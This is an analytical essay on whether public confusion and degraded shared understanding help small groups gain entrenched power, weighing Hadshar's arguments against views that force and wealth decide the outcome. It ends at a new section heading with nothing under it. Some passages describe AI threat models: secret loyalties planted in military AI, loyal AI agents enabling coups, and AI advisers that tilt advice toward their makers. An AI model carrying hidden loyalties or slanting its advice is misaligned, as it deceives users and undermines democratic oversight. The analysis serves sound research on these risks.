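# Power concentration through the loss of shared understanding

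## What it means to gain power through public confusion

Power concentration through the loss of shared understanding is the possibility that a small group gains lasting, unchecked power because everyone else can no longer work out what is happening, agree on it and respond. Most writing on how AI might concentrate power starts with who controls the most capable systems and what those systems could do for them. The question here is whether public confusion could also help a small group gain such power, either on its own or by making it easier to take power through force and money. Much of the evidence comes from research on how democracies fail and how autocracies last, little of which concerns AI.

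Suppose a government wins a fair election in a country with working courts and a free press. In its first year it lowers the retirement age for judges, citing efficiency, which forces out a third of the constitutional court. The next year a new agency takes over broadcasting licences. Parliament then lets the prime minister's office choose electoral commissioners. Each step is lawful and has a defence that a reasonable person could accept. A recording surfaces in which a minister explains the purpose of these changes, but the minister calls it synthetic, two forensic laboratories disagree about whether it is, and half the country never hears of it. Journalists argue over whether the three laws form a pattern. The constitutional court receives forty thousand submissions on the licensing law, mostly machine-written and mostly competent, and falls a year behind. By the time citizens, judges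 and editors can agree on what happened, the government controls the bodies that might have reversed the changes.

Public confusion could explain how the three laws passed. It could about as easily have been incidental, since a government with a large enough majority could have passed them even if the public had understood them perfectly. Much of the difficulty of the subject is in determining which explanation is right.

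### The terms, and a test for illegitimacy

Epistemic degradation ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge") is a decline in a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and to recognise them as shared, whether or not anyone intends it. A society can keep the first ability and lose the second. If every citizen correctly believes that the government is dismantling the courts but thinks nobody else has noticed, their beliefs about the courts are accurate and the society is still in trouble. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, based on risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an overview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought prefers the term "epistemic interference",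 by which she means the erosion of most people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interests. The word "interference" suggests a culprit, but Hadshar also applies it to decline that emerges without one.

Power concentration means that a small group gains unchecked power over decisions that affect everyone else. Writers differ widely on how much power the group must gain, and over how many people. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that the group use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that nobody be able to meaningfully contest or reverse the resulting order. It lists control over what populations know and believe as a form of disempowerment, alongside political, economic and military forms. The invented country falls well short of this definition.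 Most of the available historical cases do too, so evidence about them applies less well to the extreme case.

Democratic backsliding is the step-by-step weakening of democratic checks by people who were elected. *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, defines it slightly more broadly, as the state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy, which includes coups. Its main finding is that open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud have declined since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on themselves, has become more common. The newer forms of backsliding are hard to oppose because democratic institutions lend them legitimacy. Bermeo argues that they are also easier to reverse than the older forms, and that the dictatorships that follow are shorter-lived.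 Because backsliding does not always lead to lasting power, an explanation of one may not explain the other.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) describes entrenchment as the ways in which incumbents insulate themselves and their favoured policies from the normal processes of democratic change. Courts have mostly worried about formal entrenchment, such as changes to election rules or to the procedure for amending a constitution. Levinson and Sachs point out that politicians can get the same result by functional means, for instance with policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents. Nearly every government does some of this, which raises the question of what separates entrenchment from ordinary politics.

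Here, illegitimate entrenchment means holding on to power by disabling the means by which others could lawfully remove or restrain the holder. The test is whether citizens could still find out what the government had done, organise, vote it out, or take it before a court it does not control, if enough of them to win under the old rules came to want it gone. A measure that makes any of that much harder by damaging those means, instead of by winning support, is illegitimate even if it was enacted through proper procedure. A generous pension that keeps voters loyal passes the test because they can still vote for someone else, while giving the prime minister control of the electoral commission fails it. A law that drains the funds of trade unions that happen to finance the opposition falls somewhere between, and the test will not settle every such case.

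The test is harder to apply to confusion than to pensions, because a government may stay popular through false beliefs about it while every formal means of removing it remains intact. Its hold on power becomes illegitimate when it disables the means of correcting those beliefs. Lying in a campaign doesn't cross that line, because newspapers and courts can still expose the lie, but buying or closing those newspapers does. A ruler who merely benefits from confusion that nobody caused becomes illegitimate only by using it to disable a check on their power.

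### From confusion to lasting power in four links

The claim that confusion can entrench a ruler is a causal chain:

1. People get poorer information, or get worse at processing the information they have.
2. They fail to notice what the ruler is doing, or fail to agree about it.
3. They fail to act together while action would still work.
4. The ruler removes the checks that could have reversed the change.

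Gaining power through public confusion damages what *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls collective self-determination, a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. The paper treats institutions as systems that process information. Citizens send in demands, institutions turn them into decisions, and the public receives those decisions in a form it can contest. Damage at any stage, or to the connection between stages, weakens the whole loop.

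The distinction between harm to information and harm to how people process it matters because the second can occur even when no false statements are circulating. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) counts fabricated evidence and plausible but wrong text as harms to information. It counts fear, misplaced trust in poor AI tools, retreat into separate information bubbles, and the habit of letting machines do one's thinking as harms to processing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give an example from public administration. An agency invites comments on a rule and verifies that they all come from real people. Officials have long treated length, polish and careful argument as rough signs of how much people know and care. Once everybody drafts with AI, those features no longer indicate either, and the agency misreads the public even though every submission is genuine and admissible.

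Noticing and agreeing can also fail separately. A few specialists may notice what is happening but be unable to convince anyone, or most people may notice without being sure that others have. That uncertainty is enough to prevent action when people face a coordination problem, where acting is worthwhile only if enough others act too. For example, a judge who would defy an unlawful order alongside eight colleagues may well obey it when alone.

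Each of the links can fail. Worse information may not produce worse beliefs if people discount what they cannot check. Widespread ignorance may not matter if the few who must notice what is happening, such as a court, an army command or a handful of editors, do notice. People who disagree about what is happening may still act together for different reasons. Fear or a lack of organisation may also keep people from acting even when they agree. The final attack on the checks may fail too. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) pairs five democracies that survived such an attack with similar countries where incumbents dismantled democracy from within. Across the cases, incumbents often went after the media, civil society and the judiciary, using similar tactics.

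A good case for any one link is not enough to make a good case for the whole chain. If each link had a 50 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 6 percent of the time. If each had an 80 percent chance, the chain would hold about 41 percent of the time. These probabilities are made up, and the links are surely not independent, since a public that has lost its newspapers is likely to be worse at noticing, agreeing and acting all at once.

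Entrenched power can also cause public confusion. A ruler who has already captured the licensing agency can use it to reduce the quality of information, and 80,000 Hours expects power grabs, wealth and epistemic interference to reinforce one another in this way. Finding confusion and entrenched power in the same country is therefore little help in determining which came first.

### Unintended decline, deliberate interference and unequal understanding

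Writers on this subject often confuse three situations that differ in who intends what and in what the powerful know. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, Hadshar placed them along a spectrum from systemic to strategic.

At the systemic end, shared understanding declines without anyone intending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this epistemic erosion. In its account, no single use of AI undermines shared knowledge, but there is so much generated material that nobody can check it all, and people give up trying. AI systems also displace human authorities because they are always available and sound expert. In the invented country, this would mean that nobody organised the forty thousand submissions. It is not obvious who gains from this. Ministers read the same polluted material as everybody else, and Forethought sketches a future in which even those who think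 they are shaping the story can no longer see clearly. A state in that condition might be feeble instead of tyrannical, and the decline leads to concentrated power only if somebody is in a position to exploit it.

In deliberate interference, someone sets out from the start to gain power by confusing the public. A government might have submissions written, or pay for reports that bury a recording under other news. Propaganda of this kind needs willing accomplices, and the more it distorts the truth, the more opposition it can provoke. Forethought suggests that automation could reduce the need for accomplices by replacing them. Automation also blurs the boundary between deliberate interference and unintended decline, because a company that uses its own profits as a training signal may tilt its system's advice in its own favour without ever deciding to deceive anybody.

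Understanding can become unequal without any deception. A few people can understand events better than everyone else because they have the best models, the most data and the most computing power. This can happen even if the public understands more than it did before. Citizens with good AI assistants could follow the licensing law better than their parents would have, and still be outmatched by a prime minister's office that runs thousands of copies of a stronger model to predict which judge will resign and which newspaper will fold. The gap in understanding is what matters, and a survey of public knowledge would not measure it. Unequal understanding is also easy to combine with deliberate interference. Forethought suggests in a footnote that elites might keep a clear view for themselves and choose to keep everyone else's distorted, but leaves open whether this is more likely than a world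 where the elites are confused too.

Arguments often conflate deliberate interference with the speed of events and unequal access to analysis. An experiment which finds that fabricated news persuades few people is evidence about deliberate interference. It has almost no bearing on whether events move too fast for a court, or on whether one side can afford much better analysis than the other.

All three differ from seizing power by controlling AI systems, the subject of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Taking over a state has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse and officials who could stall. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* (2026), a map of the field, argues that loyal AI agents would remove this need. The public could then understand exactly what was happening and be unable to stop it. When a group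 gains power through confusion, the public could still stop it but does not, because people do not see the need, do not see it together, or see it too late. The two can occur in sequence, with the public confused while a small group acquires the systems that later make public opinion irrelevant. 80,000 Hours judges that epistemic interference on its own probably would not lead to extreme concentration, though it could contribute.

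### How the idea developed

In October 2020, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of an epistemically secure society in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. Such a society reliably averts threats to the processes by which it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. They ran workshops on hypothetical crises to explore what would prevent a democracy from making timely decisions. They blamed "adversaries and blunderers", as well as scarce attention, insular communities and the growing difficulty of judging whether a source deserves trust. Their concern was collective action in emergencies such as pandemics, which was also Seger's concern in a later study for the think tank Demos, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026).

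*Persuasion Tools*, a post marked as speculation by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), considered software that would make people better at changing one another's minds, from audience analysis and news feeds to a coach that advises its user on how to win over a particular person. Kokotajlo expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve, leaving "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". Even a small deterioration seemed worth worrying about, because a society that is worse at noticing problems in general will be worse at noticing dangerous AI. Kokotajlo gave a 5 percent chance that the topic mattered more than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The post included money and power for whoever controlled the tools as one of several obvious consequences.

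Hadshar made that consequence central in 2025. In *New 80k problem profile* (2025), a post introducing the overview, she wrote that she had found "surprisingly little analysis" of how epistemic interference could happen concretely, how much it would matter or how anyone could stop it. She hoped she had just missed existing work, and to some extent she may have, since political scientists such as Bermeo had studied related questions for years under other names. Her remark seems fair for AI research, however. *Extreme power concentration* estimates that perhaps a dozen people work full-time on extreme power concentration of any sort, and the papers that followed in 2026 are stronger on how AI could degrade understanding than on whether degraded understanding leads to entrenched rule.

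There are three main views on whether public confusion helps people gain power. One is that losing shared understanding can itself concentrate power. Hadshar argues in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power* (2026) that control of information has mattered in past losses of democracy and should be expected to matter again, which supports this view. Another is that force, wealth and organisation decide the outcome, and confusion at most helps those who already have them. The third is that people are harder to mislead than is feared, so widespread confusion is less likely to arise in the first place.

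## The view that losing shared understanding can itself concentrate power

Almost nobody would gain if a handful of people made all the important decisions. The public would lose its political voice, most of today's elites would lose their standing, and all but one of the AI companies would lose out to the winner. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, said her main remaining reason for doubt was that nearly everyone would therefore have reason to stop it.

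Hadshar mostly accepts the premise but gives two reasons people might still fail. Change may come too fast for institutions to respond, particularly in a sudden power grab, or people may not see what is happening in time to coordinate, even if nobody lies to them. She expects elites and the public to be busy with the threat of war, unemployment and arguments about the rights of AI systems, all of which may deserve their attention. It may also be hard to find out who has the best models or what deals large companies have made in private. A well-connected business leader might then be unable to tell ordinary collusion from the start of a permanent loss of power. Hadshar agrees that people would resist fiercely where the difference is easy to see and nothing else seems more pressing.

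The premise has two weaknesses. Hadshar raises the first herself, that people might knowingly accept a concentration of power in return for money. If AI makes anyone with capital enormously rich, the leading players could buy off those who might have opposed them. The second is that the premise fits extreme concentration much better than democratic backsliding, where most of the historical evidence lies. An elected leader who weakens the courts often has millions of supporters, some of whom want exactly that, so there is less need for confusion to explain why the leader succeeds.

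### Hadshar's one-sided case

In April 2026 Hadshar spent half an hour writing *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* in reply to sceptics. She uses the term "epistemic interventions" to mean tools that help people check claims, understand events and coordinate. She says in a footnote that she is "leaning into the bull case" because she expects others to argue the opposite, so the piece is deliberately one-sided and isn't her overall judgement.

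Hadshar starts from base rates, meaning the part that control of information has played in past backsliding and coups. For coups, she relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that they are basically coordination games in which each soldier wants to end up on the winning side and so does whatever he expects the others to do. She said in her interview with 80,000 Hours that a single battalion has sometimes taken a country by making the rest of the army believe it had already won. For backsliding, she cites several studies, which disagree about whether rulers tend to attack free speech or the courts first.

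This is looser than a standard base rate, which would compare how often rulers entrenched themselves when they controlled information with how often they did so when they didn't. The coup example also concerns what a few thousand soldiers believe over a few hours, which is very different from a public gradually losing its understanding of events over several years. Hadshar adds two reasons to expect information to matter more in future: AI could raise the limit on how well a society can reason, and both good and bad reasoning may be self-reinforcing. The first is a reason to build good tools, but it is much weaker evidence that confusion concentrates power.

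Hadshar then imagines that everyone correctly understands their own interests, and asks which of four routes to democratic backsliding, taken from work by Riedl and colleagues, would remain open.

| Route | Where it happens | Examples | If everyone understood their own interests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legislative capture | A strong party | India, Turkey, Hungary | Hard, because the party would struggle to win a majority |
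| Plebiscitary override, in which a leader uses popular votes to get past institutions | A populist president | Venezuela | Hard, for the same reason |
| Executive power grab | Weak opposition parties and institutions | Tunisia, Brazil | Possible, if the executive is strong enough to ignore its unpopularity |
| Elite collusion | Weak parties and civil society, low state capacity | Indonesia, Guatemala | Possible, through deals with powerful private actors |

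Hadshar notes the exceptions, and adds that a majority might back a power grab that really was in its interests. She asks why people facing an executive strong enough to ignore the public didn't anticipate the danger and coordinate against it earlier. That's a fair question, but it could make the view impossible to refute, because any successful use of force could then count as evidence of an earlier failure to understand.

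Her condition is also hard to meet. In the invented country with the three laws, a voter who knew exactly what each law does would also have to see how a captured electoral commission might harm them in ten years, and weigh that against a pension rise today. A public that did well on any ordinary test of political knowledge might therefore still vote for laws that disempower it.

Hadshar argues that better public understanding would strengthen the other branches of government too, because courts and legislatures respond to public opinion. Congress would be more likely to vote itself more money if everyone could see that this was in their interests, and judges would be more likely to resist an executive action if everyone could see that it was an attempt to gain power. This seems plausible while judges and legislators are still independent. But the government in the invented country forced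 out a third of the constitutional court in its first year, so even if the public understood everything by the third year, it would be appealing to a court whose membership had changed.

She doubts, however, that everyone needs to understand. Better tools for journalists, lawyers, economists or a few key decision-makers could be enough in important cases. In the interview she said that these narrower groups are probably more important checks than the public as a whole, and asked how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information in ten or twenty years. Evidence that ordinary voters are hard to fool would therefore offer little reassurance if reporters and judges came to depend on AI systems that filtered what they saw. But the thought experiment still depends on ordinary voters, because they make up legislative and plebiscitary majorities.

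### Secrecy, speed, biased advisers and persuasion

Hadshar's problem profile for 80,000 Hours lists four factors that could erode people's ability to understand events. She calls the list tentative and says some may turn out not to be problems.

Secrecy is one way shared understanding could be lost. People who seek power inside a company or government have a reason to hide what they are doing, and even an honest developer may struggle to explain what its systems can do without leaking sensitive information. Events might also move so quickly that only those with the best AI systems and the most computing power could follow them. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended it. Finally, those with superior AI could target particular decision-makers with persuasion campaigns. Hadshar imagines a separate effort to win over each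 member of Congress, with offers of money and superhuman help with re-election. A legislator could accept such an offer while fully understanding the situation, so part of what she describes is closer to bribery than to confusion.

Faster change supports Hadshar's argument only up to a point. She told 80,000 Hours that epistemic factors may matter more if AI progress is slower, because the feedback between confusion and power takes time to build. In a very fast transition, somebody could seize power before that happens, and even a public that understood everything would have no time to act.

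An invented scenario in 80,000 Hours' profile shows how the factors might combine. By 2032, a US government council controls most of the country's tax base, and a company called Apex AI holds three of the council's nine seats. The president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox that would put 60 percent of the computing power used for American AI systems under one company. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict collapse if the president goes ahead. Citizens ask their AI advisers, most of which Apex or Paradox built, and hear that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal fails. Confusion helps Apex protect its power, but Apex had already acquired the seats, the revenue and the council's infrastructure by other means. This fits Hadshar's judgement that epistemic interference would contribute to extreme concentration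 but probably wouldn't produce it alone.

Hadshar nevertheless suggests in *New 80k problem profile* that it might have "an early-ish point of no return". She reasons that a society that can no longer make sense of events will probably lose every other contest too. The two judgements are compatible, just as losing a smoke alarm doesn't start a fire but makes any fire that does start likely to do more damage. Yang and colleagues, thirty researchers including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, also urge action before institutions lose their resilience. They are concerned with society's ability to handle risks of all kinds, so they support Hadshar's worry about timing more than her claim about who ends up with power.

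### Unintended decline and deliberate interference

The four factors include both intended and unintended harm. Forethought's 2026 article, by Hadshar and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, separates them into "the bad" and "the ugly".

Shared understanding could begin to decline unintentionally if the world became harder to understand. Technology might change too fast for even the best AI tools to make sense of it. As AI systems write and pass on more of what people read, ideas would also spread and mutate faster, and Forethought suggests that attention-grabbing ones could increasingly beat true ones. The tools people adopt for help might make matters worse. Good reasoning is often hard to define, so an early but flawed tool could win people's trust and keep it after better ones appeared. People absorbed in separate streams of generated content would also have less attention for the institutions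 that check facts, and would be harder to bring together for anything important. This fragmentation bears most directly on power because it could prevent collective action even among people whose own beliefs were accurate.

According to Forethought, deliberate interference includes propaganda, attacks on the means people use to work things out, and surveillance. AI could tailor propaganda to its readers, and new models trained on that propaganda could pick up the same slant. People who spend hours talking to AI companions might be exposed to more persuasion than human campaigners could deliver at scale. Someone could also cast doubt on trustworthy institutions, sabotage fact-checking tools, bury important information in technicalities, or publish many readable reports about something else. Under surveillance, people who fear punishment for the wrong opinions would become careful about what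 they say and perhaps about what they think.

To show that powerful actors would try such things, Forethought cites Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, the tobacco and sugar lobbies, campaigns to cast doubt on climate science, and CIA operations to spread confusion. These examples are good evidence of willingness but much weaker evidence that confusion concentrates power, because the actors gained very different things from it. The tobacco companies, for example, delayed regulation of their product but did not gain control of a state.

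Forethought introduces its discussion of deliberate interference with a passage from *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) by the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Arendt wrote that the ideal subjects of totalitarian rule are "people for whom the distinction between fact and fiction" and the distinction between true and false no longer exist, rather than convinced Nazis or Communists. If Arendt is right, a ruler doesn't need the public to believe anything in particular, as long as people stop expecting to find out what is true.

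A commenter on the article described how convincing fakes might have this effect without fooling anyone. People would correctly recognise that they can't tell what is real, so they would stop checking and fall back on loyalty to their own side. An experiment that measured only whether people believed a false story would miss that harm. However, Arendt's sentence describes people as a totalitarian ruler would want them, which fits a regime already in power at least as well as one still seeking it.

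### Why confusion may harm democracies more than autocracies

In 2018 similar disinformation campaigns appeared to stabilise the government in Russia but destabilise the United States. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier proposed an explanation in *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018). They distinguished common political knowledge, which people in a society broadly agree on, from contested political knowledge, which they disagree about. Their definition of common knowledge is looser than the strict one, which also requires everyone to know that everyone else knows.

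In a stable democracy, people agree on how elections work, who the parties are and what they stand for. They don't know who will govern after the next election, and this uncertainty gives the parties a reason to compete for voters with different solutions to the country's problems. In a stable autocracy, by contrast, everyone must know who is in charge and will stay in charge, but nobody should be sure which opposition groups are genuine, how popular they are, or who might join them. Doubt about political actors and their support therefore helps an autocrat and harms a democracy. In the paper behind the article, *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), Farrell and Schneier conclude that "flooding" public debate threatens democracies in ways that it does not threaten autocracies.

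Tunisia illustrates the autocratic side. Before the Arab Spring, its government made everyone support it in public, so citizens could not tell how many others hated it. According to Farrell and Schneier, the government was too slow to pay attention to Facebook, where people could talk about how much they detested their rulers. When an incident set off a protest, they could quickly organise mass demonstrations. The political philosopher Faik Kurtulmuş draws a similar lesson from Chinese censorship in *Learning From The Enemies Of Freedom*, arguing that free expression is a source of collective power because it helps people build the common knowledge they need to solve coordination problems. This point about common knowledge fills a gap in Hadshar's thought experiment, since everyone could correctly understand their own interests without knowing that anyone else did.

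For power concentration, the important case is a democracy that is turning into an autocracy. Farrell and Schneier's argument implies that doubt about parties, coalitions and vote counts could help a ruler twice, first by weakening the democracy and later by keeping an opposition from forming. But the ruler would still have to make clear to everybody who is now in charge. A coup leader needs soldiers to believe the announcement that the coup has succeeded, which could be difficult in a society where nobody believes any announcement.

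### What would have to be true

The case so far is mostly an argument about mechanisms. For the view to hold, several claims about the world must also be true:

- Rulers who dismantled democracies in the past owed part of their success to controlling or confusing information, and would have done worse without it.
- The public, or the judges, officials and journalists who mattered most, would have resisted effectively if they had understood what was happening and known that others did too.
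- Force, wealth and organisation would not have decided the outcome whatever people understood.
- Autocracies last partly because they manage what people believe, and not only because they frighten or pay them.
- AI can unsettle political beliefs on a large scale, or mislead the few institutions that matter, despite the defences that people already have.
- The damage lasts long enough for a ruler to remove the checks before public understanding recovers.

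The view would be in deep trouble if well-informed societies turned out to be no better at stopping power grabs than confused ones.

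## The view that force, wealth and organisation decide the outcome

A public can fully understand a power grab and still fail to stop it. If force, wealth and organisation decide the outcome, well-informed societies should do little better than confused ones against a strong enough ruler. Some research on autocracies fits this prediction. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, for instance, attribute the long survival of revolutionary regimes largely to cohesive elites and loyal armies. More recently, some writers have argued that AI would make public understanding matter even less, because rulers would no longer depend on large numbers of people.

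### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the capital, police to arrest protest leaders, and officials to keep the state running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, and that possibility probably stops many leaders from trying. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that AI systems could do this work instead. The president would then need only the cooperation of whoever controls those systems, or might control them personally.

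80,000 Hours describes several ways a small group could gain control of enough military AI for a coup. A government might train its systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. Someone might build a secret loyalty into the systems, so that they behave normally until that person needs them. A company or country that was far ahead in hacking might take over or disable many systems at once.

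How much public understanding would help depends on how the coup is carried out. If a government openly trained its military systems to obey the president, legislators and voters could object years before anyone used them. A secret loyalty would fail once somebody found it, but only a few auditors and engineers would have the access to do so, and even excellent political judgement among the public would be of little use to them. Once the coup had begun, a well-informed crowd outside the parliament could not persuade the machines to stand down.

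Automation would also weaken one of the best historical reasons for thinking that information matters. Singh's coordination game depends on soldiers guessing what other soldiers will do, and the actions of machines with fixed loyalties would not depend on such guesses.

80,000 Hours acknowledges a gap in the argument. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and taking over one government falls far short of controlling every important decision in the world.

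### Citizens whom the state no longer needs

Rulers need their citizens' work as well as their obedience. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep a state roughly in line with their interests. They do it explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, because the state needs their labour, taxes and military service. The implicit pressure may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. States that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. People could still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring the result.

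80,000 Hours also points out that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if people had no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert. None of this would require deceiving the public. But Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry about humanity as a whole losing influence to AI systems, even if nobody seeks power, so only part of their argument supports a claim about small groups.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power, through votes or credible threats. They compare the effect of AI with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil wells has little incentive to educate its citizens. AI could weaken that incentive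 further, because it could also replace the people who run the wells, the ministries and the army.

But oil-rich states have turned out very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per person, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, overlooks this variation when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty.

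Norway escaped the resource curse by another route. When it discovered oil, it already had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy and a press that scrutinised both. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Shared understanding plays some part in both exceptions. A threat of revolt is credible only if people can organise one. Norway's press was among the institutions that helped keep its oil money under public control. Drago and Laine doubt that Oman's route would remain available, because AI surveillance could detect nearly every serious threat to a ruler and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an uprising. Norway's route depends on what a society does before the money arrives.

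One proposal is to watch where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. This is a reasonable measure of how much a government depends on its people's work, but Norway shows that a government can get a large share of its money elsewhere and still answer to voters.

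The leverage argument depends on AI replacing most human work, including most of the work of governing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Even if progress is uninterrupted, people can influence a government without being useful to it. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. Perhaps pensioners' votes count only because governments still depend on younger people's labour and taxes. It's hard to see how anyone could test that before AI has replaced those younger people.

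Wealth could also make governments matter less. 80,000 Hours describes how a company or country could earn trillions of dollars a year from a temporary monopoly on advanced AI. If its growth outpaced everyone else's for long enough, it could hold over 99 percent of all resources. Existing institutions might survive but be unable to enforce any decision it opposed. 80,000 Hours calls this scenario speculative and notes several complications that make it less likely.

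### The fait accompli objection

If a ruler is strong enough, public opposition may come too late to matter, because people can only accept what the ruler has already done. Hadshar concedes this in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, but asks why people didn't foresee it and act sooner.

The reply is to ask about the earlier period, when opposition could still have won. In the invented country with the three laws, that was the first year, while the judges were still in place. With AI, it may be the period before automation is complete. Citizens could then use the leverage that their work and taxes still give them to demand protections that would last after that leverage is gone. This is roughly the reasoning in *Position*, which urges governments to tax AI before they lose all incentive to do so.

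But poor understanding is only one possible reason people didn't act earlier. The opposition may have been too weak from the start, or people may have reasonably judged the danger unlikely, since even societies with excellent newspapers and universities make bad forecasts. Blaming degraded understanding requires evidence that a society with better shared understanding would have seen the danger sooner, and by enough to make a difference.

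People may also see the danger but be unable to accept the losses that avoiding it would bring. Kulveit and colleagues warn that limits on AI would often sacrifice economic value, and that countries which accept this might fall behind those that don't. Suppose two rival countries would both prefer that neither automated its army, but each would be safer if it automated, whatever the other did. Both will probably automate, even if every citizen of both countries understands the situation perfectly. Common knowledge can solve a coordination problem like that of the judges facing an unlawful order, but it does much less when each side gains by automating whatever the other does. The two countries would need an agreement that someone can enforce. Better understanding might help them negotiate one and check that both were keeping to it, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to cheat, which makes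 this the hardest case for Hadshar's reply.

Hadshar does not separately address the other exception she concedes, which is collusion between the executive and powerful private actors. AI companies that paid most of a government's taxes would be obvious partners for the executive.

### Confusion as a contributing cause

A more moderate version of the view is that confusion matters, but only in combination with force, wealth or organisation. 80,000 Hours comes close to this position, tentatively judging that epistemic interference could contribute to extreme concentration but probably wouldn't produce it alone. The experts it consulted disagreed about whether power grabs, economic forces or epistemic interference matters most. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar lists the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse among the things she wishes people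 understood better.

A scenario from her interview with 80,000 Hours shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. Elections continue in the United States, and the candidate who offers the best material benefits wins. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people hear and believe. The public goes along because it is getting rich. If people would have accepted this bargain with full knowledge of it, wealth explains the outcome and the oligarchs didn't need to influence what people heard and believed. If people would have refused, the outcome also depended on their confusion.

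*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a fuller account of how the causes might combine. In a polycrisis, several harms interact and do much more damage together than they would separately. Bales suggests that some harms from AI could make society worse at dealing with the others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state, while frequent cyberattacks or accidents could exhaust institutions, as Covid did to British hospitals. Rich people might be protected from the damage and so be slow to notice it or respond. Disinformation and rapid change could leave people ignorant, distrustful and unable to agree on what to do.

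Bales describes a path to extreme power concentration in which unequal access to AI gives a few people, companies or countries an early advantage, and autonomous weapons and surveillance strengthen autocrats. Confusion makes it harder for existing institutions to intervene, for example by breaking up monopolies. Bales adds that a weakened state could be vulnerable to an authoritarian coup, after which the new rulers might make it strong again. This is one answer to the worry that general confusion would produce a weak government instead of a tyrannical one.

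Bales aims only to show that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and sets aside ways in which AI might help. According to a footnote, the definition includes catastrophes that would have happened even without the interactions. The model could therefore be correct even if the same people would have ended up in control of a society that understood everything.

### What would separate the moderate version from the strong one

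The invented figures below show how the views differ. Each is the chance that a ruler who tries to remove the checks on their power will succeed.

| View | Weak ruler, informed public | Weak ruler, confused public | Strong ruler, informed public | Strong ruler, confused public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confusion can itself concentrate power | 5% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Confusion matters only in combination | 5% | 5% | 30% | 70% |
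| Force, wealth and organisation decide | 5% | 5% | 70% | 70% |

The moderate and strong versions disagree only about strong rulers. A case would support the moderate version if the opposition lost to such a ruler because it was confused, and would have won if it had been informed. The opposition must have had the means to win, such as enough votes in parliament or a court that the army would have obeyed. Its members must also have wanted to stop the ruler, but failed to act because they didn't know what was happening or didn't know that others knew. If fear or bribery would have stopped them anyway, the case doesn't count.

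Such cases will be hard to identify, partly because people who went along with a power grab have an incentive to say afterwards that they hadn't understood it. Comparisons would help, especially between similar countries whose oppositions were about equally strong but recognised the threat at different times. If an informed and united opposition lost, that would be evidence for the strong version, though one defeat wouldn't show that understanding never matters.

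The answer may also change as AI improves. While rulers still need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, an informed opposition can refuse to cooperate, and confusion can prevent that refusal. As machines replace those people, an informed public becomes less able to stop the ruler, so confusing the public makes less difference. The moderate version could then be right while a society is deciding who will control its automated army, and the strong version could be right afterwards.

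## The view that people are harder to mislead than is feared

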